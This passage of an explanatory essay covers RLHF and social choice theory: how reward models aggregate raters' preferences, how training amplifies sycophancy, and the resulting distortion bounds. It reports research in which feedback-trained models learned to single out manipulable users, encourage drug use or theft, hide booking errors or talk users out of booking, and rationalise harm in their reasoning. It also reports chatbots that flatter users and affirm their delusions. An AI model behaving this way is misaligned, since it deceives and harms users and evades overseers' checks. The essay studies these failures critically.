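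Even if people prefer flattery only slightly, training can make a model flatter them much more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores a language model's output. The paper focuses on the language model's tendency to endorse a false belief that the user's message reveals.

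RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard mathematical version, the best possible trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model flatters people 20 per cent of the time and is candid otherwise, and flattery earns one more unit of reward. With β = 1, the trained model flatters about 40 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5 the figure is 65 per cent, and with β = 0.25 it is 93 per cent. The reward for flattery is the same in all three cases, but a weaker penalty allows it more influence.

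The formula also limits what training can do. An answer that the original model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. But if developers train the model in several rounds and measure the penalty from the latest version each time, the model can move much further from the original.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of repeatedly training a language model on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models and received thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers then trained it on those ratings. They used four settings in which harmful behaviour could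 win approval.

| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a harmful desire | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking travel | Hiding an error in the booking tool | Claim the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Persuading the user to try something that then felt good | Leave out the dangers |
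| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew worse. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, showed the same pattern.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so in another experiment only some of the simulated therapy users did. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users were described as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while behaving properly with everyone else.

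A machine scored on approvals can raise its score by encouraging harmful habits in the few users who reward it for doing so. Suppose 1,000 people use it, and 20 of them approve only if it encourages a harmful habit. Encouraging those 20 adds 20 approvals and loses none from the other 980, because they get different answers.

Williams and colleagues found these effects hard to prevent. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour remained common even when up to three-quarters of the training data came from standard safety datasets. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked people out of making them, which is harder to detect.

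Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed much of the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the model scored about the same on these tests as before training. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful answers as good for the user, so reading it would not reliably have exposed the problem.

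The main weakness of the study is that all the ratings came from simulated users. The researchers chose settings where they expected bad behaviour and made the simulated users reward it, and they call their risky-advice setting unrealistic. The experiment doesn't measure how often such behaviour arises in real products, but it shows that a small group of users can be enough to produce it, if some real users give ratings like these.

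### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Experiments have compared how much people like flattering answers with how those answers affect them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models, which on average approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either took their side or disapproved of their actions.

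Participants rated the flattering system's answers about 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. They also felt 25 per cent more certain that they were in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, some participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After critical answers, 75 per cent of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent after flattering ones.

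These experiments had no neutral system, so criticism may account for part of the difference. The researchers had found that people often took neutral answers as agreement. Being less willing to apologise also does not prove that someone is less happy. But the other person in the conflict might well be worse off, and that person does not rate the chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans who either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI system, or used none. Those with the flattering system felt more understood and felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one. But they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

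The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The neutral group felt more understood by people than by the AI system, by 0.56 points, but in the flattering group the gap was only 0.13. Friends and family may have seemed less satisfying because the system made participants feel almost as understood.

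In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of system without labels and choose one to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. A machine that gave everyone the most popular style would therefore flatter even the nearly half who preferred something else.

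More flattery doesn't always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answers to factual questions, it stayed accurate 81.9 per cent of the time if told to be objective, 59.6 per cent without special instructions, and 8.7 per cent if told to flatter strongly. About 400 people then each used one of these versions, or a mildly flattering one, to discuss policy or improve emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and satisfying than the others, but rated the flattering versions about the same as the one without special instructions.

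Which version of the model people used made no clear difference to how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. With about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed modest effects. Still, the ratings suggest that a machine trained to win approval would gain more by avoiding bluntness than by adding more praise.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar conflict. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might give people false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common kind of risk, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

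The researchers measured the risk of harm and usually could not see whether harm occurred. People who press a rating button may differ from those who don't, and some may want an AI system to decide for them. But the result makes it harder to treat a thumbs-up as evidence that a conversation was good for the person.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for developers to optimise language models for people's well-being, argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. Someone who fears that his neighbours are spying on him may need comfort without needing anyone to agree with him. If raters reward comfort and agreement together, a model learns to give both. The paper cites reports of chatbots affirming beliefs that were increasingly detached from reality, while relatives watched people treat ordinary supportive language as evidence for those beliefs.

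### What a tally of approvals counts

Like a headcount, a tally of thumbs-up ratings needs no cardinal utility. As in approval voting, each user decides what is good enough to approve. But a simple tally counts ratings rather than people, so if Ann rates a hundred answers and Ben rates one, Ann has a hundred times as much influence. Ben's neighbour, who never uses the chatbot, has no influence, even if the chatbot persuades Ben not to apologise to him.

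The tally also assumes that approval is a sign of happiness, and that it will remain one when a machine tries to maximise it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and users approve of 70, of which 63 leave them better off. Approval then looks like a reliable sign, because 90% of the approved answers help. Another 20 answers also leave users better off, but nobody approves of them because they are unwelcome truths. If training replaces those 20 with pleasant but useless flattery, approvals rise from 70 to 90, while the number of answers that leave users better off falls from 83 to 63.

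OpenAI's plan to consider long-term satisfaction suggests asking people later, which would catch some of these failures. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating a week later could record that regret. But in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt more understood by the flattering system over time, so they would probably have favoured it in a later rating too. A designer would have to ask how people were getting on with their friends and families to notice the loss.

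## Reward models fitted to many people's comparisons

In standard RLHF, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer. Developers then fit the reward model to many people's choices. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI laboratories use RLHF.

The reward is the closest thing in common use to Dolores's shorthand utility, because it is the number that models are trained to maximise. But developers calculate it from many people's preferences, which requires weighting each person's preferences, so Nisan's objection applies to it.

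### From choices to scores

Most developers turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is the logistic function of the difference in their scores, r(a) − r(b). It is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if a leads by 1, and 95 per cent if a leads by 3. A computer searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. With only two answers, if a wins a share p of the comparisons, its lead is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

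The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the best-fitting scores are unique only up to such a shift. A machine that counted a user as happy whenever an answer scored above zero would therefore be using an arbitrary threshold. Even the highest-scoring answer may be dreadful if all the others are worse.

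A lead of 1 always means a 73 per cent chance of winning, so the unit is not arbitrary in the same way. But it measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Suppose Ann slightly prefers British spelling and picks it 95 per cent of the time. Ben is ill and desperately wants correct medical advice, but he finds it hard to recognise and picks it only 60 per cent of the time. The fitted lead is about 2.9 for the spelling and 0.4 for the advice, so the spelling counts for about seven times as much.

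If Ann picked British spelling every time, widening its score's lead over the alternative's would always fit her choices better, so no set of scores would fit best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty for large scores. The penalty makes the average score zero, but this zero is a convention and doesn't mark the point where people start to be satisfied.

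In pooled comparisons, disagreement between people looks the same as indecision in one person. If 73 raters always prefer a and 27 always prefer b, the fitted reward for a is 1 higher than for b, just as it would be if a single rater chose a 73 per cent of the time. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility of a "mythical user", who may not resemble any real user.

### A voting rule that nobody chose

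Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. They proved that a reward model fitted to such choices pooled across raters ranks answers by Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each rival that each rater ranks below it.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that the fitted model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate on a different scale. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model free to give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate against a random rival equals its actual win rate, because if the prediction were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so answers with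 higher actual win rates must have higher scores.

Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank three answers a, b, c and the other 45 per cent rank them b, c, a. If a first place earns 2 points, a second 1 and a third 0, a averages 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 and b averages 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45, so b wins even though 55 per cent of raters rank a first. If raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model's fitted scores are about 0 for a, 0.53 for b and −0.99 for c.

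| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 55% | 37% |
| a against c | 55% | 73% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, and for a against b they favour the wrong answer, but they give each answer the right average win rate.

Whether b is the better choice for a machine that counts satisfied people depends on the line.

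| | Satisfied if only a first choice will do | Satisfied if either of the top two will do | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| b | 45% | 100% | 1.45 |
| c | 0% | 45% | 0.45 |

These sums equal the Borda averages. A pooled reward model therefore ranks these answers like a machine that maximises the expected number of satisfied people and assigns both lines equal probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version, in which the Borda count equals the average chance that a person finds the answer at least as good as one drawn at random. So each person's line is in effect the level of a random answer. The raters never chose this line, as approval voting would have let them do, and they may have disliked all three answers.

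The winner can also change when the set of answers changes. Suppose answer a beats answer b by 55 to 45. If we add c, a copy of b with a spelling mistake that everyone ranks just below b, then b wins. Halpern and colleagues consider sensitivity to near-copies especially important for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

A remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang gives less weight to answers in a crowded region of the space of possible answers. It requires a measure of how similar two answers are. Its guarantee also assumes that raters' preferences change only gradually as answers change, so that raters split almost evenly between near-copies. The spelling mistake violates that assumption. Even if answer a had half the weight and answers b and c had a quarter each, b would still win.

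Borda counts also let raters who understand the rule gain by misreporting their preference between two answers they don't want. If the 55 per cent who like a best pretended to prefer c to b, b's average would fall to 0.90 and c's would rise to 1.00, so a would win with 1.10.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students about college. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for their studies. Suppose this information gives 10 units of utility to each of the 20 per cent of students who need it and annoys the others, lowering their utility by 1 unit each. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80 per cent of students prefer the answer without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

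Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average utility. A reward model can also rank the wrong answer first when the majority is right about every pair. In the example with three answers, suppose the larger group values a, b and c at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group values b, c and a at 2, 1 and 0. Average utility is 5.5 for a, 1.45 for b and 0.45 for c. The majority prefers the better answer in all three comparisons, but the reward model puts b first.

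Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. They divide the highest average utility that any trained model could achieve by the average that a given method achieves, and take the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves half the highest possible average utility.

They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the probability of a person choosing one answer over another is the logistic function of k times the difference between that person's utilities for the two. The constant k is the same for everyone, and a larger k means more consistent choices. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, with an unlimited number of raters. These assumptions supply the common unit that Nisan said was missing. The limits of 0 and 1 work rather like range normalisation,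 although a person may use only part of the range. Giving everyone the same k rules out the case where Ann is simply more consistent than Ben.

The bounds depend on the quantity

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

| Method | Distortion if training can change the model freely | Distortion if the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D in the worst case | At least D in the worst case |
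| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
| Standard RLHF | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with k |

The bounds for standard RLHF also apply to direct preference optimisation, a common method that doesn't use a separate reward model. If someone would choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1 per cent of the time, k is about 4.6, D is about 2.34 and D² is about 5.5. Users would then get at least 43 per cent of the best possible average from Nash learning, and at least 18 per cent from RLHF that could change the model freely.

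Some loss is unavoidable because the chance of choosing an answer cannot exceed 100 per cent, however strong the preference. With k at 4.6, suppose 19 per cent of people value a at 1 and b at 0, while the rest value b at 0.1 and a at 0. The first group picks a 99 per cent of the time, and the second picks b about 61 per cent of the time. Each answer therefore wins about half the comparisons, even though a's average utility is 0.19 and b's is 0.08. If there are many answers like b, no method that uses only these results can reliably pick out a.

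Standard RLHF can do far worse when the answers that raters compare differ from those the model tends to write. Suppose most comparisons include an answer, c, that the original model almost never gives. The scores of two other answers, a and b, then depend mainly on how often each beats c. A tiny minority that loves b can raise its score above a's, even if the large majority likes a somewhat and b not at all. Training can't move the model far enough to give c often, so the model ends up giving b. Gölz and colleagues also show that the loss can have no upper limit if the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently.

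Nash learning looks for a way of answering that wins at least half the time, on average, against every permitted alternative, rather than giving each answer a score. With the three answers above, it would always choose a, because a majority prefers a to each of the others. When majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes answers at random, as Brandl and Brandt's rule did with the park, the pool and the library. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) criticises RLHF for passing over an answer that a majority prefers to every other. But if people are satisfied with either of their top two answers, choosing a satisfies 55 per cent of them, while b would satisfy everyone. The bounds are about average utility, so they give no reason to prefer Nash learning for a machine that maximises the number of happy people.

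### The case for pooling anyway

Pooling works well when raters differ mainly because they make mistakes. If five people each have a 70 per cent chance of recognising the correct answer and judge independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. In a related result, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model's scores rank answers by average utility if the hidden differences act as the same kind of random noise on every answer. That assumption is plausible for arithmetic or spelling, but much less so for religion or the Pell Grant.

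Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the original study, also weaken the most alarming of the bounds in a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analysed RLHF with a cap on rewards and found that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the original model writes. If the two match, the distortion grows only in proportion to k, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. They describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

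Developers can keep the mismatch small by asking raters to compare answers that the current model has just written. This is a good practical argument for pooling, but distortion measures only an average, so a method with low distortion can still leave the same minority worse off on every question.

The Borda count is appealing because it favours answers that almost everyone finds acceptable over answers that divide people. Halpern and colleagues also give the classic criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. This may suit a person who wants a factual summary better than one who wants a poem.

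### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

If training contains a voting rule anyway, developers could choose one deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the theory of collective choice should guide how developers handle disagreement.

A seemingly routine data-cleaning step can change the rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, a wins two contests, b one and c none, so a now comes first, and the same raters with the same opinions would produce a different chatbot.

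Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward models against conditions like those in Arrow's theorem. One condition is that a must score higher than b if everyone prefers a to b. The Borda count satisfies it, but a real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it uses one formula for all of them. Ge and colleagues studied formulas that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that, with these formulas, standard fitting methods can rank b above a even when every rater prefers a.

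A fitted reward model can put two answers in the wrong order even when everyone agrees which is better, because all the comparisons share the same weights. Adjusting the weight on length to fit thousands of choices also changes the scores of those two answers, and the overall fit may improve even if their order is wrong. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is rare, but they see a method that can ignore it as failing a standard that every ordinary voting rule meets. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes how Ge and colleagues adapted an existing voting rule to guarantee the conditions they wanted.

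*Differential Voting* (2026) gives developers training objectives that correspond to different classical voting rules, so they can choose the rule explicitly. In its experiments, these objectives behaved differently when people disagreed. The results don't show which rule is right, and Arrow's theorem still applies to any rule based on rankings alone.

Training a chatbot also resembles an election only in part, and Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that the differences may affect how well the classical results carry over. Voters usually choose from a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the model also changes while developers collect the data.

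### Keeping a record of disagreement

A reward model could also predict how much people disagree about an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They used a public collection of comparisons in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The training data did not show which instruction each rater had followed.

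The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1 per cent of cases. The best of the new models did so in 13.4 per cent when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. That model was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers, scoring 66.2 per cent against the ordinary model's 68.2 per cent.

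This kind of caution suits answers that some raters consider dangerous. It would work poorly for advice about the Pell Grant, which a few students badly need and most find irritating, because scores for that advice also vary widely. The researchers suggest that people review such answers, which would at least bring the disagreement to someone's attention.

Asking raters for slightly more information would help too. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, since both produce a tie. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

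Developers could avoid much of the conflict by giving different people different answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that tries to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. In the example, 55 per cent of people could then get a and the rest b, so everyone would get their first choice. This approach works for the style of a recipe, but it cannot settle where to build a library, and it gives no weight to people outside the conversation. Halpern and colleagues add that personal answers may reinforce what users already believe.

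### Standards that people negotiate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should stop treating combined preferences as the goal and instead have AI systems follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant should avoid harmful language and respect its user's right to decide.

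Part of their argument is that developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it would make the rater's life better. Even when a survey does ask people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes, adding up their answers may be a fair way to estimate enjoyment, but not to decide whether the chatbot should write the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

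Similarly, if most raters fail to notice that a remark demeans a minority, collecting more ratings from the same kind of people will not correct the mistake. Developers might do better to ask the people whom the remark would hurt. In the example with three answers, c might be the only medically accurate one. No rater puts it first, so none of the voting rules above would choose it, but a standard for medical advice would.

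Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build a machine to maximise humanity's combined preferences. It would need enormous amounts of information and computing power, and the companies and governments able to build it have their own interests. They think people with different values could agree more easily on a limited set of rules than on a way to rank every outcome.

If people still fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow rules people would accept if they negotiated, or that each group could run its own system where the effects on others are small. The first option shares a difficulty with Dolores's machine, because someone has to predict what people would say and decide how to describe the choice to them. The second does not help with systems that affect everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also leave open what would make the bargaining fair,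 a weakness shared by Narens and Skyrms's conventions.

Halpern and colleagues observe that a written set of principles for an AI system is a product of combining people's preferences, and that someone still has to decide what to do when the principles conflict. Negotiation therefore still requires weighing people against each other, but it moves much of that work to a stage where people can argue about it. This is an advantage over leaving it inside a fitting procedure that few of them know about.

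### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

Researchers have also fitted utilities to the choices that language models make between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, conclude that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases from their training data. They used a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry in which the noise follows a bell curve, and it fitted larger models' choices better, according to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026). That paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether AI systems have values at all, and that many assume their answers merely reflect biases in the training data. A good fit is evidence that a model's choices are consistent enough for a single scale to predict them. It doesn't show that the model enjoys or suffers anything, or where the consistency comes from, since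 the model could have learned it from text by people with consistent opinions. As with human raters, the zero is arbitrary and the unit reflects consistency, so a designer could not simply add a model's utilities to Ann's and Ben's.
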